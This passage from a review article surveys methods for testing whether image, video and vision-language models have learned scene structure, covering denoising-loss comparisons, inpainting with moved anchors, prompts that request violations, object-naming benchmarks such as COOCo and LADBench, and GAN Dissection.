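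Xie and colleagues also tried to separate knowledge of cause and effect from familiarity with the direction of motion. Reversing a video of a hammer breaking a vase disturbs both, whereas reversing a video of a car on a motorway disturbs mainly the direction of motion. They therefore took each model's success rate on videos with an obvious cause and effect and subtracted its rate on videos without one. Like the crossed sum, this is a difference between differences, and it removes whatever the two groups have in common. The models' results ranged from −5.2 to 5.9 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for people. LTX-Video-2B had the highest overall success rate but scored −0.2, so its success rate alone would have given a misleading picture of what it had learned.

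In *Proprio*, Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer preference. They paired real videos with generated versions that contained a physical error, and the generator's prediction error was lower for the real video in 82.2% of pairs. But a generated video can differ from a real one in many ways besides the physical error, so the pairs are not matched. More convincingly, they used the same kind of score to choose among a generator's videos or improve them, and people preferred the results for physical plausibility in about two-thirds of comparisons.

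A weak result from the loss also doesn't show that a model lacks the relevant information, because that information may have little effect on its total prediction error. In *LikePhys*, eight of nine generators had errors between 43.6% and 51.1% on IntPhys, an older set of possible and impossible events. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could predict physical plausibility from the internal activations of video diffusion models with about 81% accuracy, averaged over IntPhys and a similar set.

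### Choosing the noise level and the region

The network has to fill in most of the picture at high noise levels, where only the broad layout is visible. At low levels almost everything is visible, and the remaining errors concern fine detail. A misplaced pot should therefore affect the network's error most at fairly high or intermediate levels, while traces of editing probably affect it most at low levels.

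In Fukiage's results, the loss responded most strongly to violations at a lower noise level than the one at which it agreed best with people. This was true of 20 of the 25 generators for faces and all 25 for lighting. For lighting, the typical distance between the two levels was 44% of the range of noise levels. A tester who chose the level with the largest effect would probably get a measure that agreed less well with human judgement.

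Yuan and colleagues found that the level that best separated possible from impossible videos varied with the model and the event. They used evenly spaced levels to avoid favouring any part of the range, which is a sensible default. A tester who wants to use only part of the range should choose it with a separate set of pairs and publish the results for every level, because trying many levels and reporting only the best one will often produce an effect by chance.

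Mapping where in the picture the loss rises can also help. A pot covers only a small part of a kitchen, so averaging over the whole picture may dilute its effect. Fukiage mapped the change in loss and found that, for upright faces, it was concentrated around the altered eyes and mouth. In the lighting scenes, it spread to objects that had not changed, such as those above an altered shadow. A scene experiment could use the same maps to check whether the loss also changes at unaltered objects such as the cupboards. If the tester compares only one region, it should be the same in both pictures and include both the stove and the patch of floor.

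### Choosing the prompt

Most image generators predict noise with the help of a text prompt. If the prompt is "a pot on a stove", the picture with the pot on the floor contradicts it, and the loss may rise for that reason alone. If each picture has its own accurate caption, the difference between the captions could also affect the loss. The safest choices are an empty prompt or the same neutral description for both pictures, such as "a photograph of a room".

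The wording of the prompt may not matter much. Fukiage compared empty prompts with neutral descriptions for nine models, and the correlations with human ratings changed by no more than 0.041. Yuan and colleagues tried eight prompts for each of four events and found no significant change in the errors.

Small effects are less reliable because they can change with the prompt. Xie and colleagues used the caption of the forward video for both directions, which could put the reversed video at a disadvantage, so they repeated the test on three models with an empty prompt. Success rates fell by one to two and a half percentage points. They consider the changes negligible, but HunyuanVideo's cause-and-effect score moved from −0.3 to −2.95, a large shift given that the scores of all 13 models lie within about 11 points of one another. Small violation effects should therefore be tested with more than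 one prompt before they are reported.

### Scoring one picture under two captions

The tester can also keep the picture the same and change the caption. The model predicts the noise added to a photograph of a pot on the floor, once with the caption "a pot on the stove" and once with "a pot on the floor", and the caption with the lower loss counts as its answer. A generator used this way is called a *diffusion classifier*. Its advantage is that the picture's simplicity cancels out, because both captions are scored on the same picture.

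Some captions may lower the loss for almost any picture, so the tester should use both pictures with both captions. The mismatched combinations should have a higher total loss than the matched ones:

[L(floor picture, "stove") + L(stove picture, "floor")] − [L(floor picture, "floor") + L(stove picture, "stove")] > 0

*Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues, 2025) compared a diffusion classifier with two vision-language models, CLIP and ViLT. One task was to match objects with their properties. A model that treats a picture as a list of features may accept "a red cylinder" as a description of a picture showing a red cube and a blue cylinder. The diffusion classifier and ViLT did well on tasks of this kind.

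All three models performed poorly on relations between objects when the possible answers included both combinations from training and new ones. This result is more relevant to scene grammar, because "on the stove" and "on the floor" describe relations. It is also a reason for caution about the face and lighting results, since a loss that changes when a mouth is turned upside down may not differ between two arrangements of the same objects.

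However, the failure may come from the text. Pearson and colleagues found that CLIP's representations of relations such as left and right were very similar, and suggested that this may explain the difficulty. Some image generators use CLIP to process their prompts, so the two captions might reach the noise-predicting network in almost the same form. The network could then have learned well where pots usually go and still fail to match the captions to the pictures.

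The caption test also doesn't show which arrangement the model assigns a higher likelihood. A model can correctly match "a pot on the floor" to the photograph and still assign both arrangements the same likelihood in a kitchen. The violation test therefore has to compare the likelihoods of the two photographs under the same neutral prompt.

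## Testing what image generators draw

Outsiders can't compute a closed generator's denoising loss, but anyone who can send it prompts can collect its pictures and check where objects such as pots appear. A tester can have the generator draw ordinary kitchens, inpaint part of a kitchen, or draw a scene that violates the usual structure.

Pictures are a coarser measure than the loss because each shows only one of the many scenes the generator might have produced. If the generator puts a pot on the floor in 2% of kitchens, there is a 13% chance that none of 100 kitchen pictures will show this. Studying rare arrangements therefore takes hundreds of pictures. The tester should keep all of them, since discarding the odd-looking ones may remove the violations.

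### Free generation

The prompt should name the room and perhaps the object, but not the arrangement, as in "a photograph of a kitchen with a pot". Some generators first pass the prompt to a language model that expands it. *Can Image Generators Hold a Scene Together When Space Is Broken Apart?* (2026) examines this step in FLUX 3 Image Klein. If the expanded prompt mentions a pot simmering on the stove, the language model has supplied the arrangement. The tester should turn expansion off or at least save the expanded prompts.

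Kallmayer and Võ devised a way to score the objects in generated rooms automatically. A segmentation network divides each picture into labelled regions to identify the objects. Each object then gets two scores based on labelled photographs. Its anchor score measures how often it acts as an anchor in that kind of room, and its diagnosticity measures how strongly it indicates the kind of room. Each picture gets the highest anchor score and the highest diagnosticity among its objects.

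These scores measure only which objects are in the room. To study placement, the tester also has to record where each object is and what it rests on. Stoves appear at different heights in different pictures, so the tester can check whether the pots' height changes with the stove's, as in the moved-anchor test.

As with COinCO, an automatic detector may miss objects in unsuitable places, and it may also accept an object that nothing supports. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a version of the generator FLUX.1-dev trained to get high scores from object detectors. This version frequently produced implausible pictures, including one with a napkin floating in mid-air. People should therefore check a sample of the pictures.

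Kallmayer and Võ used their anchor and diagnosticity scores in an experiment on whether people can tell generated rooms from photographs. Five GANs, each trained on one kind of room (bedrooms, conference rooms, dining rooms, kitchens or living rooms), produced the 150 generated rooms, and the researchers did not select among the results. Fifty people judged which pictures were real, and the area under the curve rose from 0.60 at 50 milliseconds to 0.92 at 500. Another 44 people said which of the five kinds of room they saw.

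Anchor scores predicted how real a picture seemed (standardised coefficient 0.18) but had almost no effect on categorisation (0.01), which depended much more on diagnosticity (0.53). High diagnosticity made a generated room slightly less likely to seem real.

These results bear only indirectly on what the GANs had learned. The effect of anchors on realism did not depend on whether a picture was a photograph or generated, so it mainly reflects how people judge rooms. The anchor score also ignores location, so a stove on the ceiling would count as much as one on the floor. Each GAN had trained on a single kind of room, so it had little opportunity to put a bed in a kitchen. The experiment used natural variation in the GANs' output to learn about people. A test of the GANs would need to compare the positions of objects in their images with an association baseline.

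### Inpainting with the anchor present, absent or moved

Inpainting gives the tester control over the scene. To test which objects the model associates with a location, the tester masks a region above a stove, gives a neutral prompt and records which object the model draws. To test where the model tends to place a particular object, the tester asks for a pot, masks one location after another and records how often a pot appears in each.

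Either version becomes more informative if the tester also removes or moves the stove. A washing machine of the same height can replace it, so that a pot still has something to stand on. These invented results show how often the model draws a pot when asked for one:

| Scene | Mask at the usual stove height | Mask near the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Stove in its usual place | 90% | 20% |
| Washing machine, no stove | 50% | 10% |
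| Washing machine, with a stove top on the floor | 60% | 80% |

Without a stove, the model draws far more pots at the usual height than near the floor. Position in the frame could explain this difference. A stove elsewhere in the picture raises the share of pots by 10 percentage points at both heights, as co-occurrence predicts. A stove directly under the mask raises it by 40 points at the usual height and 70 near the floor. Subtracting 10 points for co-occurrence leaves 30 and 60 points, so the stove's location matters. As with the other moved-anchor tests, the tester still has to try a different landmark and an unfamiliar pan.

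The closest published experiment is *HiddenObjects*, which had the generator Qwen-Image inpaint 50 kinds of object into photographs. For each photograph, the researchers requested an object in 1,004 boxes of various sizes and positions. A detector then checked whether the model had drawn the requested object. On average, the model succeeded in about 78 of the boxes.

Ten people checked the results for 50 scenes. Each saw nine boxes on the original photograph, three of which had passed the detector's check, and picked the three most plausible places for the object. Boxes that had passed made up 73.3% of their choices, and two people's choices overlapped by 72.5% on average. The detector's result matched the majority human judgement for 87% of individual boxes.

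So the places where Qwen-Image can draw an object are roughly those that people consider suitable. This doesn't show that the model uses the other objects in the scene to find those places. The researchers did not move or remove anchors, and they excluded implausible combinations of object and scene. The maps of successful boxes also contain biases from photography. Benches, for example, cluster at the bottom centre of the picture, although a bench could be anywhere on the ground. A tester should check how well each object's average map, which ignores the particular scene, predicts people's choices.

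Some failures have nothing to do with scene structure. Diffusion models inpaint small regions badly, so a model may fail to paint a pot on a distant shelf only because the mask is too small. The masks should therefore be the same size in every condition. The model may also add a small table or a burner under a pot near the floor. These images need their own category, because counting them as successes would hide a possible sign that the model has learned that pots need support.

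*HiddenObjects* also offers a graded score, which is finer than recording only success or failure. The score measures how much the network's predicted noise changes when the prompt includes the object's name. It tends to be larger when the model goes on to draw the object. A threshold on this score identified 80.4% of the failures after only two of the 20 denoising steps. Computing the score requires access to the network, but it could reveal a weak effect of the stove even when the model never draws the pot.

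### Prompting for a violation

The simplest procedure is to prompt the generator for a violation, such as "a kitchen with a pot on the floor". The tester also needs an ordinary prompt of similar length with the same objects, such as "a kitchen with a pot on the stove", and many pictures from each prompt. Scoring should separate pictures that show the violation from those that show the typical scene instead, mix the two or leave out an object. A single score for how well the picture matches the prompt hides these differences.

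Nuyts, Cartuyvels and Moens tested an early form of this in *Explicitly Representing Syntax Improves Sentence-to-Layout Prediction of Unexpected Situations* (2024). Their models converted a caption into a layout, a set of labelled boxes for the objects, rather than a picture. The researchers built the test set, USCOCO, by replacing an object in ordinary captions with a random object of a different type. People then chose the most fitting of four candidate layouts, and the final set has about 2,400 unexpected scenes. Their co-occurrence patterns were 47% similar to those in the training data, where 100% means identical, compared with 99% for ordinary test scenes.

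The object score in the table measures whether a layout contains the right objects. The pair score also accounts for the distances between them. A perfect score is 1.

| Text input to the layout model | Objects, ordinary | Objects, unexpected | Pairs, ordinary | Pairs, unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 0.656 | 0.566 | 0.349 | 0.213 |
| Normal caption | 0.670 | 0.576 | 0.375 | 0.229 |
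| Caption with its grammar marked | 0.690 | 0.600 | 0.398 | 0.255 |
| Grammar marked, with a training loss to preserve it | 0.685 | 0.641 | 0.379 | 0.318 |

All the models did worse on unexpected scenes. Shuffling the words made little further difference. This favours the association account, because it suggests that the model with normal captions relied mostly on which words were present.

Marking the grammatical structure of the sentence, as distinct from scene syntax, raised the pair score for unexpected scenes only slightly. The gain was much larger when Nuyts and colleagues also added a training loss that made the layout model preserve that structure. But a control with crude, automatically assigned sentence trees reached 0.278 with the same loss, so about half of the improvement did not depend on accurate grammar. The comparison with ordinary scenes is also imperfect, since the ordinary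 layouts come from photographs and the unexpected ones from a script that swapped boxes.

Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*. They made sure the generator received their exact prompts, then had people select the pictures that matched. DALL-E 3 did much better than its predecessor on basic prompts, with average agreement above 0.8 for relations such as "on", "in" and "near". It did significantly worse when they swapped the two objects, as in "a rabbit chasing a tiger".

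Swapping the objects reduced agreement a lot for "on", "in" and "chasing", but hardly at all for "near" and "touching", where the swap doesn't change the meaning. This shows that unusual word order alone wasn't the problem. Fu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the scenes' rarity in the training data. As a rough measure of rarity, they used the probability that a language model assigns to each prompt. Its correlation with agreement was only 0.09, so it accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Counts of the actual arrangements in the training data might explain more.

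DALL-E 3 also had trouble with most prompts that combined three objects and two relations, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder. A generator that can't handle several relations may fail to draw a violation for that reason alone. People only judged the images in these experiments, so there is no human score for drawing. The direct comparison with people used a different task, learning a relation from example pictures, and people outperformed all five vision-language models tested.

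### Prompts that contradict learned associations

Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, examined how generators revert to typical scenes. For example, generators asked for a butterfly in a bee's hive often draw a butterfly on a flower. The paper defines a *contextual contradiction* as a case where one concept has an association that conflicts with another part of the prompt, as the association of butterflies with flowers conflicts with the inside of a hive.

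They also measured how strongly each word affects each part of the picture. With the prompt "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" affect the area around the hand, but "writing" affects it more, and the picture shows her with a pen.

Their remedy relies on the fact that a diffusion model sets the layout of a picture in its first steps and fills in detail later. A language model writes a sequence of prompts, beginning with one that suits the layout but avoids the conflict. To draw a lion doing a handstand, the generator receives the prompt "a man is doing a handstand in the park" for steps 1 to 4, a prompt for a man in a lion costume for steps 5 and 6, and a prompt for the lion for the remaining 44 steps.

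A vision-language model, GPT-4o, scored how well the pictures matched the original prompts, on a scale from 20 to 100:

| Generator | WHOOPS! (500 prompts) | Hard subset (100 prompts) | ContraBench (40 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 78.9 | 44.3 | 57.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev, staged prompts | 85.1 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, staged prompts | 85.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 |

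People also judged that the staged version matched the prompt better in 81% of comparisons with ordinary FLUX.1-dev and 70% of those with Stable Diffusion 3. On simple prompts without contradictions, staging made almost no difference (93.1 against 93.5).

The improvement shows that the generators could draw many of these scenes once the layout was in place. The original failures therefore came at least partly from how the words set up the picture in the early steps, rather than entirely from an inability to draw the objects or poses.

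Few of the prompts in the two smaller sets test scene grammar. The supplement to *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* lists both sets in full. They include dirty dishes in a bathroom sink (a semantic violation) and a chandelier hanging low to the ground (a syntactic one), but many other prompts concern famous characters, animal poses or logos. A tester could use the scene prompts on their own and pair each with an ordinary counterpart.

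The supplement also reports that FLUX often switches to a cartoon style for unrealistic prompts, even when the prompt asks for a photorealistic picture. A score that covers only objects and relations misses this. The switch could be used to measure whether the generator treats a violation differently, provided that the ordinary prompts don't produce cartoons just as often.

### Newer generators

These DALL-E 3 scores are now a poor guide to what the best generators can draw. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) checks pictures against requirements such as the number, size and position of objects. FLUX.1-dev satisfied 3.9% of the prompts, its successor FLUX.2-dev 19.1% and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 86.9%. *GenOlympiad* (2026) reports that GPT-Image-2 also succeeded with a still life whose prompt specified eight relations among the objects, including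 an eraser inside a bowl and a phone leaning against a bottle. However, the prompt asked for exactly eight objects but named ten, so no picture could have met every requirement.

But following a complicated prompt is different from drawing an improbable scene. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 generators on 1,092 scenarios, each with three prompts. The first prompt describes the ordinary world. The second changes a law of nature or society and states the visible result. The third makes the same change but omits the result, so the generator has to infer it. A vision-language model scored the pictures from 0 to 1.

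| Generator | Ordinary world | Changed law, result stated | Changed law, result not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

Every generator did worse when the prompt changed a law, though the gap was smaller for the strongest ones. The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat, because if a generator scored below 0.5 on the ordinary prompt, Lei and colleagues set its other two scores for that scenario to zero, even if those pictures were good. The automatic judges also agreed with people less on the changed-law pictures than overall, so a tester should have people score those pictures.

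In a smaller experiment that is closer to a semantic violation, Lei and colleagues compared 113 pairs of rarely combined concepts with common pairs. Ten open generators scored 0.92 to 0.99 on the common pairs and 0.80 to 0.90 on the rare ones. So they could draw most rare combinations, and this kind of rarity alone can't explain the larger drops in the main test.

### What a failure or a success means

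If a generator puts the pot on the stove when the prompt asked for the floor, the cause could be a structural rule or just a strong association, as with the editing tools that resisted putting doors in the sky. Knowing the rule wouldn't by itself explain the failure, since people know it and can still draw a pot on the floor.

Control prompts can narrow down the cause. If the generator can draw a cardboard box on the kitchen floor, it can follow the phrase "on the floor". If it also fails to draw a pot on a low open shelf, which is unusual but acceptable, the problem is probably rarity. A failure limited to arrangements that break a rule would be better evidence that the generator has learned scene structure. Another control is to describe the pot without naming it. When Lei and colleagues replaced the names of key objects and properties with descriptions, scores rose by 0.01 to 0.09 for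 all ten open generators. Particular words therefore explain some of the bias towards typical scenes, but probably not most of it.

A successful violation is ambiguous too. The generator may have flexible knowledge of kitchens, or it may place any object wherever the prompt says. The tester needs to know what it does when the prompt leaves the location open:

| Location left open | Floor requested | Likely interpretation |
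|---|---|---|
| Pot usually on the stove | Pot on the floor | The generator has a preference that the prompt can override |
| Pot usually on the stove | Pot on the stove | The preference overrides the prompt, or the generator can't handle the phrase |
| Pot in arbitrary places | Pot on the floor | The generator follows the prompt but shows no sign of scene structure |
| Pot in arbitrary places | Pot in arbitrary places | The generator can't control placement |

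Even the first row is compatible with the association account, since a stored typical position could produce the preference. A more demanding prompt states one change and leaves its consequence open. For example, the tester could ask for a kitchen during building work with the stove top on the floor, and mention a pot without saying where it is. If the pot moves to the floor with the stove top, but not when the prompt puts a microwave there instead, the generator has used the relation between pot and stove.

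With a closed generator, a language model may have added that relation when it expanded the prompt. The result would then be evidence about the whole system rather than about the network that draws the picture. Inpainting a pot into a photograph of the same kitchen avoids much of this problem, as long as no language model uses the photograph to rewrite the prompt.

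## Testing vision-language models on objects out of place

Vision-language models answer in words, so a tester can ask them about an object that breaks the rules of a scene. In the simplest task, the tester marks a region of a picture, usually by giving its coordinates, and asks the model to name the object there. The object suits the scene in one picture but not in another, and a model that uses the scene to identify objects should do better with the first.

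Visual noise helps show whether a model's answer comes from the object or its surroundings. When noise hides one of them, the model has to rely on the other. Noise over the whole picture serves as a comparison for both cases.

### How COOCo tests naming

Filippo Merlo and colleagues used this task in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, first posted in 2025. They started with 2,241 COCO photographs that contained a single marked object, such as a laptop, and no people or animals. A classifier gave each photograph one of 29 scene labels, such as "kitchen" or "cubicle office".

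The researchers then chose inanimate replacements of about the same real-world size. To grade how well each one suited the scene, they measured the similarity between its name and the scene label in ConceptNet Numberbatch, a set of word embeddings. In one office picture, for example, a large piece of ham replaces the laptop. One inpainting model erased the original object and another drew the new one. A LLaVA vision-language model then checked that the new object was there, and the researchers discarded the pictures that failed. The final set has 18,395 images:

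| Version | Images |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 1,862 |
| Object erased | 1,862 |
| New object of the same type | 1,848 |
| New object, high relatedness to the scene | 1,771 |
| New object, medium relatedness | 5,572 |
| New object, low relatedness | 5,480 |

Merlo and colleagues tested KOSMOS-2, Molmo, xGen-MM (also called BLIP-3), Qwen2.5-VL and two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision. All six are small by current standards, with at most about 7 billion parameters. The researchers counted an answer as correct if its CLIP text embedding was similar enough to that of the object's correct name. If the object was a car, for example, "SUV" was just above the similarity threshold and "truck" was just below it.

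When the object was clearly visible, the models correctly named about 80% of both the original objects and the new objects of the same type. They named about 50% of the highly related replacements and 40% of the others.

### Does the scene help or distract?

On average across the six models, moderate noise on the surroundings improved naming in most conditions, even for the original objects. Full noise improved naming further only for objects with low relatedness. Merlo and colleagues conclude that the scene interferes with a model's naming of an object that doesn't belong.

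Part of the improvement may also occur because a clear patch in a noisy picture shows the model where to look, which helps if it misreads the coordinates. This could explain the gain for original objects, but not the additional gain for unrelated ones. Drawing a box around the object in every version would separate the two effects.

The researchers studied the smaller LLaVA-OneVision model (0.5 billion parameters) in more detail and also tested it on the VISIONS photographs, which contain no inpainting. The table gives the percentage of objects the model named correctly. Any hidden part of an image was covered with full noise.

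| Object | Nothing hidden | Surroundings hidden | Object hidden | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COOCo, original | 83.7 | 84.7 | 22.8 | 20.0 |
| COOCo, same type | 85.5 | 83.6 | 22.2 | 25.3 |
| COOCo, high relatedness | 51.8 | 49.0 | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| COOCo, medium relatedness | 38.3 | 36.7 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| COOCo, low relatedness | 37.6 | 37.7 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| VISIONS, belongs | 37.9 | 33.0 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
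| VISIONS, does not belong | 22.7 | 22.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Hiding the surroundings made almost no difference to how well this model named objects that didn't belong, as long as the objects were visible. When the objects were hard to see, the surroundings distracted the model. It named 3.0% of the objects with low relatedness to the scene when noise covered the whole picture, but only 0.7% when the surroundings were clear.

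Clear surroundings should help a model name a hidden object that belongs in the scene. In VISIONS they did, raising the number of correct names from 3 to 24 out of 330 pictures. In COOCo, accuracy rose by less than three percentage points for original objects and fell for new objects of the same type. When the model did name a hidden object correctly, its answer tended to be closer in meaning to the scene label than its correct answers for visible objects were, as one would expect if it was guessing from the scene.

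More recent models can also rely too much on what is nearby. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Have Human-Like Spatial Commonsense?*, placed a black rectangle over part of a photograph of many similar objects and asked whether it hid another of these objects. GPT-5.6-Terra wrongly answered yes for 10.7% of the rectangles that covered only background, compared with 0.3% for people. In one such case, the rectangle was outside a complete circle of chairs, and the model apparently gave too much weight to the nearby chairs and too little to their arrangement.

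### Problems with the comparison

Editing traces could explain why COOCo's new objects of the same type scored slightly higher than the untouched originals, but the inpainting model may also have drawn unusually typical examples. The LLaVA check could have contributed too, because it removed new objects that a similar model couldn't recognise, while the originals apparently weren't checked this way.

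A larger problem is that most of the drop in accuracy has little to do with whether the object belongs in the scene. In the table, accuracy is 34 points lower for highly related replacements, which also suit the scene, than for new objects of the same type. It is only another 14 points lower for replacements with low relatedness. The original objects come from a few everyday categories, and many of the replacements may be harder to name. A fairer comparison would use only objects that appear in both the high and low relatedness groups.

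The relatedness grades come from word similarity, so they also can't separate scene structure from association. The effect isn't peculiar to these grades, since it also appears in VISIONS, where people judged whether the object belonged. But an object that people consider out of place usually has a low co-occurrence with the scene too. Syntactic violations could help separate the two, but COOCo contains none, because every replacement is where the original object was.

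### Attention to the object

As a vision-language model generates each word, it gives different weights, called *attention*, to different parts of the picture. Merlo and colleagues divided the smaller LLaVA-OneVision model's attention to the object by its attention to the surroundings. This ratio was generally higher when the model named the object correctly, and it peaked in the middle layers of the part of the network that processes the image.

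Objects that didn't belong received more attention than objects that did, even when the model misnamed them. A model can therefore respond to a violation internally without showing it in its answer. The same pattern appeared in VISIONS, so inpainting traces can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers also report that attention was lowest for objects that fitted moderately well and rose again for those that fitted best. They compare this with people's eye movements, which show a similar U-shape. The evidence for a U-shape in the model's attention is weak. The curve accounts for about 4% of the variation that a straight line leaves unexplained in VISIONS, and for less than 0.2% in COOCo. The tests also appear to count each picture three times, because the model named about 200 VISIONS pictures correctly but the analysis has 600 data points. This repetition would make the result look more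 certain than it is.

### Naming an object and noticing that it is wrong

A model shown soap on a stove may call the soap a pot, the expected object, may correctly call it soap, or may report that soap doesn't belong there. COOCo can't detect the third response because its prompt limits the answer to the object's name.

A wrong name can be evidence that the model has learned what belongs in a kitchen, even though it missed the violation. A correct name is no evidence that it noticed anything. The tester therefore needs a separate score for each response. In this invented example, the model sees the soap in 100 kitchens and 100 bathrooms:

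| Model's answer | Soap on the stove | Soap on the bathroom sink |
|---|---|---|
| "Soap" | 70 | 90 |
| "Pot" | 20 | 1 |
| Something else | 10 | 9 |

The violation lowers correct naming from 90% to 70%, a drop of 20 percentage points. The *intrusion rate*, the increase in answers that name the expected object, is 20 − 1, or 19 points. Almost all the additional errors are "pot", which suggests that the kitchen influenced the answer. If the additional errors were spread over many names, the soap might just be harder to see on the stove. The tester should repeat the test with a pot in both rooms, in case one object is easier to name. With an open model, the tester can also compare the probabilities of "soap" and "pot", which may reveal an influence too weak to change the answer.

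To measure noticing, the tester starts a new conversation and asks "Is anything out of place?" about the kitchen with the soap and the same kitchen with a pot. Suppose the model picks out the object on the stove in 50% of the pictures with soap and 5% of those with a pot. The formula for d′ from the human experiments then gives a score of z(0.50) − z(0.05), or about 1.64. The tester has to apply the same rule to both pictures, because the score will be too low if any complaint counts as a false alarm but only a complaint about the soap counts as a hit.

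Asking a model to name the object is a poor test of syntactic violations. A pot is likely to be in a kitchen even when it is on the floor, so a model that guesses from the scene will name it correctly. Mistakes about location reveal more, so the tester can ask "Where is the pot?" and count how often the model answers "on the stove".

Yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present can also reveal the influence of expectations. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked models about 25 objects that were present and 25 that were absent. GPT-5 made no errors when the present objects suited the scene and the absent ones didn't. Its F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false reports, fell from 100 to 61 when the researchers used the same photographs but asked about unexpected objects that were present and expected ones that were absent. For the full benchmark, they used GPT-5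 and CLIP to choose objects that were surprisingly present or absent. Like COOCo's grades, this builds association into the test. It may also disadvantage GPT-5 in particular, because the set includes present objects that GPT-5 had judged unlikely.

### How well newer models notice violations

In *LADBench*, Kondapalli, Radovanovic and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models notice faults in a scene. They used more than 1,000 generated pictures, including one of a mailbox in the middle of a road. They first gave the model each picture with no text. If the model didn't mention the fault, they told it that something was wrong and asked it to find the problem. They also used both steps on 100 ordinary photographs to measure false alarms.

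| Model | Faults found without a prompt | False alarms | Remaining faults found after being told | False alarms after being told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.8% | 0% | 51.4% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.6% | 1% | 59.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.2% | 3% | 33.0% | 80% |

The models missed about half of the faults when they received only the picture, but they rarely invented any. Once told that something was wrong, they usually reported a fault even in an ordinary photograph, so the additional hits are weak evidence that they noticed the faults. When a third prompt suggested that there might be an anomaly and asked the model to look closely, GPT-5's false alarm rate dropped to 1%, while Gemini's was still 56%. The ordinary photographs were mostly real landscapes, so they differed from the generated pictures in much more than the fault. *CDH-Bench* (2026) controls for this better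 by pairing each of its 300 unusual pictures with an ordinary counterpart.

The task also affects what a model reports. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which four models either counted pairs of ribs in an image or described everything they saw, including anything unexpected. When asked for a description, they mentioned an out-of-place disc in 67% to 96% of cases. During the counting task, the rate ranged from 0% for two OpenAI models to 70% for the best model. A model's failure to mention a violation during a naming task is therefore poor evidence that it can't detect one.

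A model's failure to notice an oddity also doesn't show that it lacks the relevant knowledge. In *CAVE*, Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe what was odd in real photographs. GPT-4o had the highest F1 score with a basic prompt, at 51%. When the researchers described the oddities that GPT-4o had missed, it correctly explained 85% of them. But the descriptions were in words, so the explanations may reflect what the model learned from text rather than knowledge of how scenes are laid out.

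Only *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* gives separate scores for objects in unsuitable scenes and for physically impossible pictures, such as those with floating objects. A picture counted as correct only if the model correctly answered all six questions about it, which covered both naming and noticing.

| Model | Ordinary pictures | Unsuitable scene | Physically impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
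| GPT-4.1 | 86.1% | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 55.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.0% | 57.5% | 54.7% |

People scored 96% on the unusual pictures overall. All eight models did worse on the impossible pictures than on the unsuitable scenes, by 0.7 to 6.9 points. The gap doesn't show that syntactic violations are harder, because the two groups show different objects and scenes, and some pictures belong to both. The models are also several generations old.

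Neither this benchmark nor LADBench has a separate category for objects that are misplaced but physically possible, such as a pot on the floor. A tester could fill this gap by asking current models the naming, location and noticing questions about SCEGRAM's ordinary, misplaced and floating versions of the same scene.

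## Looking for scene structure inside the network

Two models can produce the same pictures by different means. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small diffusion models to draw two coloured shapes from prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". One model gave each word a fixed random code, and another used a pretrained language network to encode the whole prompt. The first model got the spatial relation right in 84% of pictures and the second in 81%. When the prompt had an extra "the" before the second shape, the first model scored 86% and the second only 50%.

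Violation tests also leave the cause of a result uncertain. A violation cost for the pot on the floor could come from a stored typical height for pots, an isolated fact about pots and stoves, or a general representation of what goes where. With an open model, a tester can look for the cause in the *activations*, the numbers each layer calculates on the way to the network's output.

A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on these activations, can show that they contain some piece of information, such as whether the pot is on the stove, but not that the network uses it. In a GAN, each layer's activations determine the whole picture, so they must contain information about every visible object. A powerful enough probe could extract that information from any layer. To find out whether the network uses it, the tester has to change the activations that carry it and check whether the output changes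 as predicted.

### Finding and switching objects in a GAN

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), an early landmark, combined both steps. It examined GANs that each generate one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. Each layer of these networks produces a stack of coarse maps. Each map, called a *unit*, shows how strongly the network responds to one learned feature at each location.

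To match units to objects, the researchers generated pictures and had a segmentation network label the objects. They enlarged each unit's map to the size of the picture, marked where the unit was strongly active and calculated

overlap = (area both active and covered by the object) / (area either active or covered by the object)

One unit in the dining-room GAN had an overlap of 0.34 with tables that varied in colour, material, shape and viewing angle. The kitchen GAN had units for stoves and cabinets. Most object units were in the middle layers, while later layers mainly had units for materials, edges and colours.

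Overlap is only a correlation, so Bau and colleagues then intervened. They turned units off by setting them to zero, and on by setting them to their average value where the object appears. For each kind of object, they searched the 512 units in a layer for the 20 with the largest effect.

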